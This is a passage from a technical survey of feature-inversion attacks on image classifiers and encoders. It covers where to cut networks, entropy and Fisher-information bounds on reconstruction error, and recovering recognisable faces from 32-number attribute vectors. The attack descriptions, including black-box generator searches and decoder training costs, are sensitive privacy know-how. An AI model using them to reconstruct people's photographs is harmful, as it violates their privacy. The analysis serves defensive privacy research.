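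The method also showed that pooling removes information about position. On digits that had been randomly shifted, rotated and stretched, a network that pooled each grid by taking its maximum kept about 4.5 nats (6.5 bits) less information than one without pooling. That is enough to distinguish about 90 positions, and the samples did show the digit in different places, but with the same style and rotation. The squared-error decoder produced only a blur, which hid that the style had survived. ResNet-50 pools by averaging, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it suggests that a pooled latent can lose an object's position and keep much of its appearance.

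A digit classifier overfitted by training on only 100 examples without dropout (the random switching-off of values during training) kept considerably more information about its inputs than a normally trained one. In the normal classifier, the bound for every layer rose and then fell during training, even though the network used ReLU. This supports Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's compression claim, but the bound would also fall if the information stayed in the latent and became harder for the model to extract.

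### Where the error jumps

Liu and Zhu looked for where to cut a network so that an attacker gets the least information. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, each with 12,288 colour values, and then trained decoders on other pictures from the same set. The table compares cuts in IR-152, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, and in VGG19.

| Network and cut | Values in the latent | Mean squared error |
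|---|---|---|
| IR-152, block 40 | 16,384 | 0.018 |
| IR-152, block 50 | 8,192 | 0.057 |
| IR-152, class probabilities | 10 | 0.169 |
| VGG19, block 30 | 32,768 | 0.066 |
| VGG19, block 39 | 32,768 | 0.137 |

Their PSNR figures are about 4.8 decibels higher than the usual formula gives for these errors, so the errors are best compared only with one another.

In IR-152, the error stayed below 0.02 up to block 48 and rose sharply at block 49. Liu and Zhu attribute such jumps to a shift from representing the picture to representing its class. Cuts at or beyond the jump gave more than four times the error of shallow cuts. In VGG19, the error doubled between blocks 30 and 39 although the latent kept the same number of values, so narrowing cannot be the cause there.

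The jump in error came earlier in a VGG19 trained to recognise 530 faces, beginning around block 26. Reconstructions from its deepest layers converged on a typical frontal view of each person. An attacker can't recover the original photograph from these layers but can still see who is in it, which is the sensitive information in a face recognition system.

Cutting the network later also puts more computation on the device. The device must run more than 78% of IR-152's weights to reach the jump, compared with 2.5% of VGG19's. Residual connections carry early features deep into the network, which probably explains why the jump comes so late in IR-152.

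### The within-class radius

Liu and Zhu's theory rests on how tightly the latents of one class cluster. The within-class radius of class c is defined by

R² = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μ‖²,

where the sum runs over the N latents of that class and μ is their average. Differential entropy, the version of entropy used for continuous values, then has an upper limit for a latent of D values:

h(Z | class c) ≤ (D/2) ln(2πe R²/D).

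A smaller radius lowers the limit. Liu and Zhu conclude that less information about the picture can get through, so the attacker remains more uncertain about it.

The theory assumes, without a test, that each class's latents follow a Gaussian distribution, but its limit on entropy holds even if they don't. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so any other distribution with that covariance has entropy below the limit. For a single value with R² = 1, the limit is 1.42 nats. If the value instead always falls very close to +1 or −1, with a spread of 0.01 around each, R² is still about 1 but the entropy is −2.49 nats. If the Gaussian assumption is wrong, the theory would therefore overstate the attacker's uncertainty.

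The units cause a more serious problem. If a device divides every latent value by ten, R² falls a hundredfold and the formula gives a much stronger privacy guarantee, but the server can undo the change by multiplying by ten. To get actual bits, one has to add D log₂(1/Δ), where Δ is the step to which the device rounds each value. Liu and Zhu include this term in an appendix but leave it out of their main bound. With it, a latent of 8,192 values with a standard deviation of 1, rounded to the nearest 0.001, can hold about 98,400 bits. The raw picture takes up 98,304 bits, so in this case the bound guarantees nothing. The theory also infers that entropy falls at the jump by comparing the upper limits for two kinds of layer, but a smaller upper limit does not prove that the entropy is smaller.

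The clustered latents of the four cats have an R² of only 0.000125 but still identified each picture. A small radius therefore protects the picture reliably only if the device also rounds the latent or adds noise.

The evidence for the jump therefore comes from the experiments, whose results depend on the attacker's resources. At block 50, the decoder's error was 0.021 on the roughly 10,000 pictures it had trained on and 0.057 on new ones. At block 40, the errors were 0.012 and 0.018. The block 50 decoder had partly memorised its training pictures, so training on more pictures might have narrowed the gap. Better decoders lowered the error by 35% at block 40 but by only 14% at block 50, which suggests that block 50 really is harder to invert. However, none of these decoders used a pretrained image generator, as FIA-Flow does.

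Liu and Zhu also shrank the radius at block 49 of IR-152 by training with label smoothing, which teaches the classifier to aim for slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Label smoothing raised the attacker's error in the deep layers without lowering the classifier's accuracy. But they argue that it makes the shallow layers easier to invert, so it would be a poor choice for a network cut at an early layer.

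### The last block of a vision transformer

The third network in these experiments was a vision transformer, which divides the picture into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch from block to block. It had six blocks, 256 patches and one extra list, the class token, which gathers information for the label. Each list had 128 values, so every block produced 257 × 128 = 32,896 values, 2.7 times as many as the picture contained. The decoder rebuilt the pictures accurately even from the output of the last block.

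Liu and Zhu attribute this to the size of the output, but the attack did badly on block 39 of VGG19, which outputs almost exactly as many values. A likelier reason is that, in the standard transformer design, the classifier reads only the class token after the last block, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove detail from the patch lists.

With the same design, a device that has run all six blocks can avoid this problem by sending only the 128 values of the class token and keeping the patch lists. When Liu and Zhu attacked the class token alone, its behaviour under label smoothing matched their theory for class-like layers. But this leaves the server almost nothing to compute, and a server that needs the patch lists, for example to locate objects, would still have to receive them.

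### Decoders for frozen encoders

Many systems now use a general-purpose vision encoder and train only a small classifier on top of it. Researchers who build image generators have trained decoders that reconstruct images well from the features of such encoders, without changing the encoders' weights. They call the encoder and decoder together a representation autoencoder. A feature inversion attack could use the same decoder.

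In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained decoders for three encoders and scored them by rFID, which measures the statistical difference between a set of reconstructions and the originals (lower is closer). MAE, trained to fill in hidden parts of pictures, scored 0.16. DINOv2, trained on images without labels, scored 0.49, and SigLIP 2 scored 0.53. All three did better than Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, which was built for reconstruction and scored 0.62. Halving or enlarging DINOv2's latent made little difference.

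These scores are weak evidence of leakage, because rFID doesn't compare each reconstruction with its original. Zheng and colleagues also trained their decoders to produce realistic detail, and some of that detail may be guesswork.

PSNR compares each image with its reconstruction. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (Singh, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sums the outputs of DINOv3's last layers position by position, so the latent stays the same size however many layers are used. *Rethinking the Reconstruction–Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2026) averages 23 layers and trains the decoder on random selections of them.

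| Decoder | Layers combined | PSNR | rFID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard design, as reported by Singh and colleagues | Last only | 18.93 | 0.60 |
| Singh and colleagues | Last 7 | 22.57 | 0.29 |
| Singh and colleagues | 23 | 27.03 | 0.18 |
| Du and colleagues | 23 | 27.52 | 0.42 |

Combining 23 layers raised the standard design's score by 8 decibels, which means its squared error fell by a factor of more than six. Classification accuracy barely changed, with a linear classifier reaching 85.39% on the last layer alone and 85.24% on all 23. Two latents of the same size that are equally useful to a classifier can therefore differ greatly in what they reveal. Du and colleagues found that the shallowest five layers contributed most to the reconstructions, but their decoder still rebuilt pictures faithfully from a single middle layer. Sending a server several layers separately exposes at least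 as much as sending only the most revealing one.

The encoder's training also affects how much it reveals. SigLIP was trained only to match pictures with text, while SigLIP 2 was also trained to write captions and predict hidden parts of pictures. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained the same kind of decoder for both, and SigLIP 2 gave significantly better reconstructions at all four image sizes. Together with MAE's result, this suggests that an encoder reveals more when its training rewards keeping local detail.

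Ordinary classifiers seem to differ less from one another at their deepest grid. In *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, Shu (2026) trained decoders like those of Dosovitskiy and Brox on ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt. Their reconstructions on ImageNet had an LPIPS between 0.89 and 0.92, which is very poor, whereas decoders using 23 layers of DINOv3 reached 0.09. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the encoders, because the DINOv3 decoders were trained on LPIPS itself and could use the shallow layers.

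The size at which researchers compare pictures also affects the score. Shu enlarged CIFAR-100 pictures from 32 pixels before giving them to ResNet-18. The decoder's outputs had an LPIPS of 0.68 at the enlarged size and 0.56 after Shu shrank them back to 32 pixels.

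## How far does a smaller latent limit the fidelity of a reconstruction?

Two latents of the same size can reveal very different amounts of a photograph, as the decoders for DINOv3 showed, but size still limits how faithful a reconstruction can be. For a linear encoder, which computes each latent value as a weighted sum of the input values, this limit has an exact formula.

### A linear encoder without noise

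Suppose that the input has d values that vary independently, each following a Gaussian distribution with variance s². The encoder outputs m different weighted sums of them, where m is smaller than d. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate from these sums exactly where the input lies along m independent directions. The latent contains nothing about the other d − m directions, so the attacker's best guess there is the average, with an expected squared error of s² per direction. Spread over all d values, the lowest possible error is

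s²(1 − m/d).

If a network were linear and the colour values of its input independent, a latent with half as many values as the input would halve the attacker's mean squared error compared with having no latent. ResNet-50's pooled latent has 1.4% as many values as the cropped photograph, so under the same assumptions it would lower the error by only 1.4%, which would raise PSNR by 0.06 decibels.

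Photographs are much easier to reconstruct than inputs whose variance is spread evenly, because most of their variance lies in a few directions. For example, an input might have four independent directions with variances of 100, 10, 1 and 1. Without a latent, the mean squared error per value is 112/4 = 28. A latent that holds only the position along the first direction removes 100 of the 112, or 89% of the variance, and leaves an error of 3. If all four directions had a variance of 28, a latent of the same size would remove only 25% and leave an error of 21. Both latents are a quarter of the size of the input, but the first improves the attacker's reconstruction by 9.7 decibels and the second by 1.2.

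This can happen even if the encoder doesn't pick out the strongest direction. Suppose it adds the four values together, and each value averages zero across inputs. The sum, e, depends mostly on the value that varies most, so an attacker who sees e would estimate that value as 100e/112, the next as 10e/112 and the other two as e/112 each. These estimates remove 81% of the variance and leave an error of about 5.5. If the encoder outputs only the last value, the attacker can remove less than 1%. Random mixtures are closer to the plain sum than to this worst case, which helps explain why random filters pass on so much of a picture.

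### Counting the directions that get through

A trained network behaves almost linearly for small changes around one photograph, although it isn't linear overall. The Jacobian is a table of how much each latent value changes in response to a slight change in each input value. Its singular values measure how strongly the encoder transmits each independent direction of change. Its effective rank is the number of directions the encoder transmits with appreciable strength.

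Researchers define "appreciable" in different ways. *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* (2026) calculates a participation ratio for image encoders by squaring the sum of the singular values and dividing by the sum of their squares. Four equal singular values give 4, while singular values of 100, 10, 1 and 1 give 1.24. Another method counts every direction whose singular value reaches a threshold. If the threshold is one hundredth of the largest value, the second set gives a count of 4, because its two smallest values just reach it.

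The right definition for a privacy question depends on how precisely the attacker sees the latent. An attacker who has the exact latent can recover even a faint direction by scaling it up, as Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrated with a reversible network. If the latent contains noise with a standard deviation of σ, multiplying by 1/a to undo a singular value of a also multiplies the noise, and leaves an uncertainty of σ/a about the input in that direction. The attacker can then recover only the directions with large singular values.

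### The Fisher-information bound

An attack can prove that an encoder leaks, but a failed attack may only have been a weak one. A lower bound on the reconstruction error holds for every attack, including ones nobody has invented. *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information* (Maeng, Guo and colleagues, 2023) derives such a bound for encoders that add Gaussian noise to their output.

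Consider a single input value x, with the latent equal to ax plus noise of variance σ². The Fisher information, a²/σ², measures how tightly the latent pins down x. If the attacker also knows that x follows a Gaussian distribution with variance s², this prior contributes 1/s². The two contributions add, and the lowest possible error is

1 / (a²/σ² + 1/s²).

With a, σ and s all equal to 1, the error is 0.5, half of what the prior alone would give.

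For a picture with d values, the Fisher information becomes a matrix, JᵀJ/σ², where J is the Jacobian. The prior term becomes a matrix S, which records how sharply a picture's plausibility changes when the picture changes slightly. Maeng and colleagues reduce each matrix to one number, its average diagonal entry, and obtain

MSE ≥ 1 / (F + P),

where F is that number for the latent, averaged over all inputs, and P is that number for the prior.

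The older Cramér–Rao bound is 1/F, without the prior term. It covers only unbiased attacks, whose guesses would average out to the true input if the encoder added fresh noise many times. An attack that always guesses the average picture is biased, and its error equals the variance of the data however noisy the latent is. Maeng and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Gaussian inputs with 784 values and a standard deviation of 0.05. At high noise, the error of an attack that used the prior fell below the Cramér–Rao bound, but never below the new one. It levelled off at 0.0025, the variance of the inputs.

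The proof requires smoothness that real systems lack, so Maeng and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth alternative. They also added noise to the pictures themselves, because photographs sit near a thin surface where plausibility changes abruptly. No attack on CIFAR-10 went below the bound when the picture noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, but one did at 0.01. They suspect that their estimate of the prior fails close to the surface, so the guarantee for photographs depends on how accurate that estimate is. The bound is also an average over inputs, so an unusual photograph may be easier to reconstruct than it suggests.

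### The conditional-entropy bound

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, start from the uncertainty that remains once the latent is known. Their proof has four steps:

1. For a given latent, the best answer is the preimage average, and the total squared error is the sum of the preimages' variances λ₁ to λ_d along d independent directions.
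2. Among all distributions with those variances, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the entropy is at most ½ Σ ln(2πe λᵢ).
3. An average of logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so the entropy is also at most (d/2) ln(2πe λ̄), where λ̄ is the mean of the variances.
4. Averaging over all latents and solving for λ̄, which is the error per value, gives

MSE ≥ (1/2πe) exp(2H(X|Z)/d).

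H(X|Z), here a differential entropy in nats, equals H(X) − I(X;Z), so the lower bound on reconstruction error falls as the latent carries more information about the input. One extra bit per input value reduces the bound to a quarter, or by 6 decibels.

Because H(X) is unknown for photographs, Xia and colleagues replace it with a fixed number and call the result a relative entropy score. They trained several VGG11 classifiers with different amounts of noise in the latent, cut each after two convolutional layers and attacked it with a decoder. The decoder's error rose roughly exponentially with the score, as the formula predicts. The score can therefore rank encoders, but it doesn't give a lower bound on an attacker's error.

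### The spectral bound

Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, return to the Fisher-information matrix but avoid reducing it to one number too early. Their bound is

MSE ≥ (1/d) Tr[(E[JᵀJ]/σ² + S)⁻¹],

where E is the average over inputs and Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Maeng and colleagues take the trace and then invert it, whereas Hwang and colleagues invert the matrix and then take the trace.

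Suppose the Fisher matrix has two directions with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and the prior term is zero. The latent determines the first direction to within a variance of 1 and the second only to within a variance of 100. The bound of Maeng and colleagues is 2/(1 + 0.01) = 1.98. The spectral bound is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5, which for a linear encoder is exactly the error of the best attack. The first direction dominates the sum of the eigenvalues, so inverting that sum hides that the second direction is almost lost.

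The entropy bound falls between the other two. With Gaussian inputs and a linear encoder, all three bounds average the same leftover variances in different ways. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an attacker whose prior has a variance of 10 in each direction.

| Bound | Kind of average | Leftover variances 1 and 100 | With the prior, 0.91 and 9.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maeng and colleagues | Harmonic mean | 1.98 | 1.65 |
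| Xia and colleagues | Geometric mean | 10 | 2.87 |
| Hwang and colleagues | Arithmetic mean | 50.5 | 5.00 |

If the encoder transmits every direction equally well, the three averages agree. The more uneven the transmission, the further they spread apart.

### When a bound falls to zero

A lower bound of zero offers no guarantee. It doesn't mean that the attacker succeeds.

Most deployed encoders add no noise, so an attacker can in principle recover exactly whatever they transmit, and the leftover variance in each transmitted direction is zero. Harmonic and geometric means are zero if any of their terms is zero. The Fisher and entropy bounds are therefore zero for the encoder that outputs one of the four directions above, although no attacker can get an error below 3.

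An arithmetic mean has no such problem, and Hwang and colleagues derive a version of their bound for encoders without noise. It counts only the directions that never affect the latent:

MSE ≥ (1/d) Tr[(UᵀSU)⁻¹],

where the columns of U are those directions. For inputs with equal variance this gives s²(1 − m/d), and for the encoder that keeps one direction out of four it gives 3, both of which are exact.

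This version fails for a different reason, which is the encoder's curvature. For example, an encoder could take a point on a map and output only half the square of the point's distance from the centre. For a point due east of the centre, a small step east changes the output, but a small step north barely does. For a point due north, the reverse is true. Averaged over all points, every direction affects the output, so U has no columns and the bound is zero. But the attacker can't tell from the output whether the point lies east or west. By symmetry, the attacker's best guess is the centre, and the error is as large as with no latent.

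The same holds with a thousand input values of variance 1 and a single output. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is added to that output, the Fisher and spectral bounds are 0.0001, while the true minimum error is 1. The entropy bound is much closer, at 0.98, because the output carries only about 11 bits, spread over a thousand values. None of the three bounds is best for every encoder.

ReLU networks are curved in a similar way, since the filters that output zero differ from photograph to photograph, so almost every direction matters for some picture. Hwang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as absent if its eigenvalue in the average matrix is below one ten-thousandth of the largest. Without a threshold, the noise-free bounds were valid but very loose. No attack broke them at one ten-thousandth, but some did at one hundredth. The threshold is therefore based on tests with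 particular attacks. The theorem doesn't cover it, because an attacker with an exact latent could still amplify the directions treated as absent.

### Tests on Gaussian pictures, digits and photographs

Hwang and colleagues compared their bounds with attacks on artificial Gaussian pictures, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For Gaussian pictures and a linear encoder W, the best attack has an exact formula. Without noise it is

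x̂ = μ + W⁺(z − Wμ),

where μ is the average picture and W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W. The attacker starts from the average picture and makes the smallest change that reproduces the latent. The error of this attack matched the bound at every latent size. That confirms the mathematics, but it was the case in which the bound should be exact.

The experiments on digits and photographs used two attacks. One was a 500-step search for a picture whose latent matched the target, with a diffusion model as the prior. The other was a decoder trained on squared error. With random linear encoders, the search did better when the latent had more values than the picture, and the decoder did better when it had fewer. The spectral bound held against both attacks and was reasonably tight in most settings. With a little noise, it rose sharply once the latent became smaller than the picture. The bound of Maeng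 and colleagues was tight only when the latent was much larger than the picture. Each measurement on digits or photographs averages only 16 pictures, so small differences between attack and bound mean little.

Hwang and colleagues also tested the effect of signal strength separately from size, by keeping the latent as large as the input and making the encoder transmit some directions much more weakly than others. As this unevenness grew, the older bound stayed flat, while the spectral bound and the attackers' errors rose. A reconstruction can therefore lose fidelity even when the latent has as many values as the input, provided there is some noise to hide the weak directions. On digits and photographs with very uneven encoders, the attackers' errors were well above the spectral bound.

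The bound was loosest for trained networks cut in the middle or late, which is where a privacy engineer would most like to use it. The attackers' errors there were far above the bound. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the bound may not account for everything that depth removes, or that the attacks may have been too weak. Their design makes the second explanation likely. They ran only the search on deep encoders because training a decoder for each one would have taken too long, but the decoder had done better in their own tests on small linear latents.

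The estimate of S is another weak point, because a bound computed from it is itself only an estimate. Hwang and colleagues take theirs from a diffusion model, whose prediction of the noise in a picture also shows which small changes would make the picture more plausible. When they check it against a condition that every correct S satisfies, it violates the condition in some directions, though less often and less severely than estimates from the method Maeng and colleagues used.

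The best possible error is no larger than the error an attacker achieves. Perera and colleagues give a version of this limit for individual pictures. They predict a spread around the average code, and the total of that spread estimates the average's squared error. Any mistake in the predicted average adds to the total, so the estimate tends to be higher than the best possible error. It applies to Stable Diffusion's codes, though, and an error in a code doesn't translate directly into an error in pixels.

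### How small is small enough?

Absolute errors are hard to interpret. On MNIST, for example, an attacker can get a fairly low error by drawing any white squiggle on a black background. Hwang and colleagues therefore compare the bound with its ceiling, the value it would take if the latent revealed nothing. Their ratio to ceiling (RTC) is ln(ceiling/bound), so an RTC of 0 means the latent doesn't help the attacker at all.

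Reconstructions showed little meaningful content once RTC fell below 0.01, where the guaranteed error is 99% of the ceiling. With equal variances, RTC is −ln(1 − m/d), or about m/d for small latents. An RTC of 0.01 then corresponds to a latent about a hundredth the size of the picture, or roughly 31 values for a CIFAR-10 photograph. This rule of thumb comes from random linear encoders and tiny pictures, and larger photographs have more redundancy for an attacker to exploit.

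Even at an RTC of 0.005, some reconstructed sevens, ones and zeros were still recognisable. Hwang and colleagues explain this by averaging all the MNIST images that share a label. For those digits, the average looks much like any individual image, so an attacker who learns only the label, which is at most 3.3 bits, already has a fair reconstruction. The average of all cats in CIFAR-10 doesn't resemble a particular cat. They conclude that if someone reports an accurate digit classifier whose latents prevent even this much reconstruction, the attack was probably too weak. This probably applies to Samuelson's decoder for MNIST digits.

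Trained networks with narrow layers are a more realistic test. Xia and colleagues inserted a layer of eight channels at the cut and trained a decoder on its output. The table gives the decoder's squared error on new pictures.

| Pictures | Accuracy without the narrow layer | Accuracy with it | Error without it | Error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.86% | 90.87% | 0.0014 | 0.0041 |
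| TinyImageNet | 53.73% | 52.77% | 0.0022 | 0.0103 |
| FaceScrub (faces) | 86.69% | 85.12% | 0.0011 | 0.0025 |

The error grew by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.7, and accuracy fell by one or two points. The reconstructions were still good, at about 24 decibels for CIFAR-10 and 26 for the faces. The result also depended heavily on the task. CIFAR-100 has pictures of the same size as CIFAR-10's but a hundred classes. On it, the decoder reached 31.5 decibels through a narrow layer with the same number of channels, which is better than its result on CIFAR-10 with no narrow layer. The likely reason is the same as for the VGG16 networks trained on ten and a hundred classes, although Xia and colleagues did not test it.

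### Bounds on perceptual distance

Squared error misses much of what makes a reconstruction harmful. Hwang and colleagues extend their bound to any measure, such as LPIPS, that compares two pictures by the squared distance between their features in another network. The bound grows when the encoder discards directions the measure is sensitive to, and shrinks when the prior makes those directions easy to guess.

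In the experiments, the LPIPS bound held against every attack and was tight when the latent had about as many values as the picture. For smaller latents it was loose and nearly flat, so it can't show how much a further reduction helps.

A likely cause is that Hwang and colleagues sort the directions into only two groups, those that reach the latent and those that don't, and give every direction within a group the same weight. The same method underestimates plain squared error. For the encoder that keeps one direction out of four, the discarded directions have variances of 10, 1 and 1, so the true total error is 12, but the two-group method gives 3²/(1/10 + 1 + 1) = 4.3. With a separate group for every direction, the same formula gives 12. Hwang and colleagues also suggest that more groups might tighten the LPIPS bound, but leave this to later work. They estimated the terms of the bound from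 only eight pictures, with random probes, because LPIPS produces so many features that an exact calculation would take a great deal of computation.

*From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (Bourne and Allison, 2026) uses entropy to derive an LPIPS bound. Its attacker watches a model being trained with noise and tries to reconstruct one training picture, so the results don't apply directly to latents. But the method addresses a weakness that the entropy bound also has for latents. The weakness is that a geometric mean is small if even a few directions have little variance, as many do in pictures. For the variances 100, 10, 1 and 1, the geometric mean is 5.6, while the error without any information is 28.

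Bourne and Allison rotate the values so that each mixes all the directions equally, then apply the bound to small blocks. In the example, each rotated value has a variance of 28. However, the calculation has to count all the leaked information against every block. If one bit leaks, blocks of one value give a bound of 28/4 = 7, against 4.0 for all four values together. If two bits leak, the blocks give 1.75 and all four together give 2.8. Bourne and Allison therefore try several block sizes and keep the best bound. Applying the method to a latent would still require a reliable upper limit on I(X;Z), which is hard to obtain for a trained network without noise.

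### Portraits from 32 numbers

Exact pixels can't be recovered from very short latents, but a recognisable face requires much less information. Anderson and Martinetz (2025), in *Revealing Unintentional Information Leakage in Low-Dimensional Facial Portrait Representations*, trained a ResNet-18 to describe a portrait with a short list of attributes. In one setting, it output 32 numbers for attributes such as emotion, hair, brightness and the angle of the face. In the other, it output 40 numbers for a different set of attributes that didn't include the angle. Neither task required the network to record who the person was.

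The attack needs only black-box access. A small network turns the latent into inputs for StyleGAN, a generator that produces realistic faces in stages, with pose in the first block and facial features in the next two. Anderson and Martinetz trained two versions of the small network, one to match the original image's pixels and one to match its features in FaceNet, a face recognition network. They fed the second version's output to the two blocks for facial features and the first version's output to the rest, which combined a likeness of the face with the right pose and colours.

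Nineteen people then tried to match each reconstruction to its original among five portraits that would give similar attribute numbers. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, and participants could decline to answer. The table compares the results with those of a blurrier decoder that Ziqi Yang and colleagues published in 2019.

| Numbers | Method | Mean squared pixel error | Right answers | Wrong answers | Right answers for the best portrait |
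|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | Anderson and Martinetz | 0.342 | 42% | 27% | 79% |
| 32 | 2019 decoder | 0.078 | 29% | 51% | 79% |
| 40 | Anderson and Martinetz | 0.430 | 36% | 25% | 68% |
| 40 | 2019 decoder | 0.075 | 39% | 34% | 53% |

The 2019 decoder's pixel error was less than a quarter of the newer method's in both settings. It produced something close to an average face, which tends to have a low squared error. But with a latent of 32 numbers, people recognised its faces less often than the newer method's and picked the wrong person more than half the time. With 40 numbers, its faces led to slightly more right answers than the newer method's, but also more wrong ones. The newer method therefore has a clear advantage in likeness only in the 32-number setting.

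The often-quoted 79% is the rate for the single best portrait, and the means of 42% and 36% are a fairer summary. These means are about twice the rate of guessing, even though participants often declined to answer. Around 60% of those who did choose were right.

Automatic face recognition gives a weaker result. Anderson and Martinetz measured the distances between originals and reconstructions in two recognition networks not used in training. For the 32-number vectors, the average distance in VGG-Face was 0.00031, compared with 0.0005 between unrelated portraits. In OpenFace it was 0.0037, the same as between unrelated portraits. A person choosing among five candidates has an easier task than a system searching a large database, and the study doesn't establish that such a search would work.

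Some details did come from the vector rather than the generator. In the 40-number setting, portraits taken from the side produced reconstructions at a similar angle, although angle was not one of the attributes. In the 32-number setting, the reconstructions usually distinguished brown hair from other colours, although brown hair was not an attribute either. An encoder trained to output a few attributes can thus pass on others through small variations in its outputs.

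Each portrait has 256 × 256 pixels in three colours, or 196,608 values, and 32 numbers can determine only a tiny part of them. The guaranteed pixel error is therefore large, but the face can still be recognisable, so a bound on pixel error does not show whether identity is protected. That would require a bound on identity itself, such as one that measures distance in a face recognition network. The general formula of Hwang and colleagues allows that measure, but they tested only squared error and LPIPS.

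## Does a smaller latent make reconstruction cheaper?

The attack on 32-number portraits involved both the victim's latent, which was the 32 numbers the encoder released, and the attacker's latent, a longer list of numbers that controls which face StyleGAN draws. Papers call both "latent", so a claim that a smaller latent reduces the resources an attack needs can refer to either.

The size of the latent and the size of the space the attacker searches are independent. The victim's engineers choose how many values their encoder sends out, but the attacker chooses the search space and can change it without touching the victim's system. For a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels, the attacker could search over its 786,432 colour values or over the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's code for it, whatever network they are targeting.

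A smaller search space usually helps the attacker, up to a point, and several experiments support this. A smaller victim latent seems to reduce the attacker's storage but little else. This second conclusion rests mostly on reasoning, because a limited search in December 2026 found no experiment that varied only the size of the victim's latent and measured the resources the attack used.

### What an attacker pays for

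An attack can use four resources: pairs of photographs and latents to train on, queries to the encoder, one-off training, and time for each new picture. A black-box attacker gets one pair from each query, so the number of pairs equals the number of queries. A white-box attacker who searches for a matching picture runs the encoder thousands of times per picture. Ren and colleagues argue that so many queries make the search easy to detect, but an attacker with the weights can run a private copy, where queries only take computing time.

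Early work showed that an attacker can reconstruct each image faster by first training a decoder. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search took 6 seconds per image on a graphics processor, while Dosovitskiy and Brox's decoder took about 5 milliseconds. However, training each decoder took 15 to 60 passes through the ImageNet training set, or 19 to 77 million images processed in total. If a camera sent one latent per second, the search would need six days to process one day's latents, and the decoder would need seven minutes. Training therefore suits a server that receives a steady stream of latents, while an attacker with a single target would need less computation to search.

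Later attacks need far fewer pairs. The table includes DIA, a diffusion-based attack from 2024.

| Attack | Training pairs | Work for each new picture |
|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi | None | Hundreds of search steps |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox | 1.28 million | One pass through a decoder |
| DIA | 40,000 | Many steps of a diffusion model |
| FIA-Flow | 4,096 or fewer | One pass through three networks |
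| Perera and colleagues | 68,410 | 20 evaluations of a flow network |

Ren and colleagues also trained FIA-Flow on as few as 128 pairs from the late cut of ResNet-50. PSNR fell from 20.31 to 19.01 decibels, and the share of reconstructions with the same main object as the original image fell from 18.0% to 12.5%. ResNet-50 still classified 27.7% of the reconstructions correctly, about the same as for Deep Image Prior, a search that uses no pairs.

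FIA-Flow used fewer pairs, but its training did not shrink in proportion. Each of its two training stages ran for 64,000 steps of eight images, or 125 passes through the 4,096 pairs. The attack also starts from Stable Diffusion, which others had already trained to model what photographs look like.

Perera and colleagues retrained FIA-Flow on the same pairs as their own method and measured how long each took to train. On ConvNeXt, FIA-Flow took 103 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and their method took 56. They attribute the difference to the fact that their method does not decode pictures or compute a perceptual loss during training.

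Their method is slower on each new picture, though ten evaluations gave almost the same LPIPS as twenty. To get sharp pictures from a single evaluation, they trained a second network to map the first one's starting codes directly to its finished codes. This lowered the single-evaluation LPIPS from 0.421 to 0.184 but raised the total training time to 111 hours. Perera and colleagues doubt that speed matters much, because inversion would run either occasionally or on a server with plenty of computing power.

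### Searching a generator's inputs

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GAN You See Me?*, introduced GLASS, a white-box attack that searches the inputs of StyleGAN. They attacked a ResNet-18 that classified people in portraits as attractive or not, and trained StyleGAN on portraits of other people. Each portrait had 64 by 64 pixels, or 12,288 colour values.

StyleGAN normally converts 512 random numbers into 512 "style" numbers and gives each of its layers a copy, which makes ten copies for pictures of this size. GLASS first searches the 512 starting numbers. A small change in these can alter the face a great deal, which helps the search escape poor solutions. It then lets the ten copies vary separately and searches all 5,120 style numbers for a closer match.

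Searching over generator inputs is easier than searching over pixels because nearly every candidate is a face. A huge number of the possible settings of 12,288 pixels produce a similar latent but look like static, and using the generator removes most of these false matches before the search begins.

A smaller latent does not reduce the computation in each step, because each step has to run the generator as well as the encoder, forwards and backwards. Li and colleagues gave GLASS and the older searches the same 20,000 steps, so the benefit appeared in image quality. At the network's third block, GLASS had an LPIPS of 0.140, compared with 0.298 for the better of the two older searches. Li and colleagues concede that optimising one image at a time is less efficient than training a decoder.

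A small search space matters more to an attacker who cannot backpropagate through the encoder. The simplest way to find how each number should change is to alter them one at a time and query the encoder each time, which takes 12,288 queries per step for the pixels and 512 for the starting numbers. Li and colleagues used CMA, which needs fewer queries. It draws a group of candidates, keeps the ones whose latents match best, and draws the next group near them. They report that 2,000 rounds were enough to reveal useful information about a face.

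The results were still much worse than with the weights. In a similar setup, Qiu and colleagues found that GLASS reached 29.3 decibels at the earliest cut with the weights and 18.4 without them. An ordinary decoder, which needs only pairs, reached 25.1, so training one was the better choice there for a black-box attacker who could collect enough pairs.

Searching a generator can only return pictures that the generator can produce. If the victim's face is outside that range, the search returns the nearest face within it, which may look just as realistic as a correct one. Li and colleagues tested this with a generator trained on a different collection of portraits. The PSNR of GLASS++, an improved version of the attack, fell from 26.56 to 23.95 decibels, and adjusting the generator's weights during the attack recovered only 0.27 decibels of the loss.

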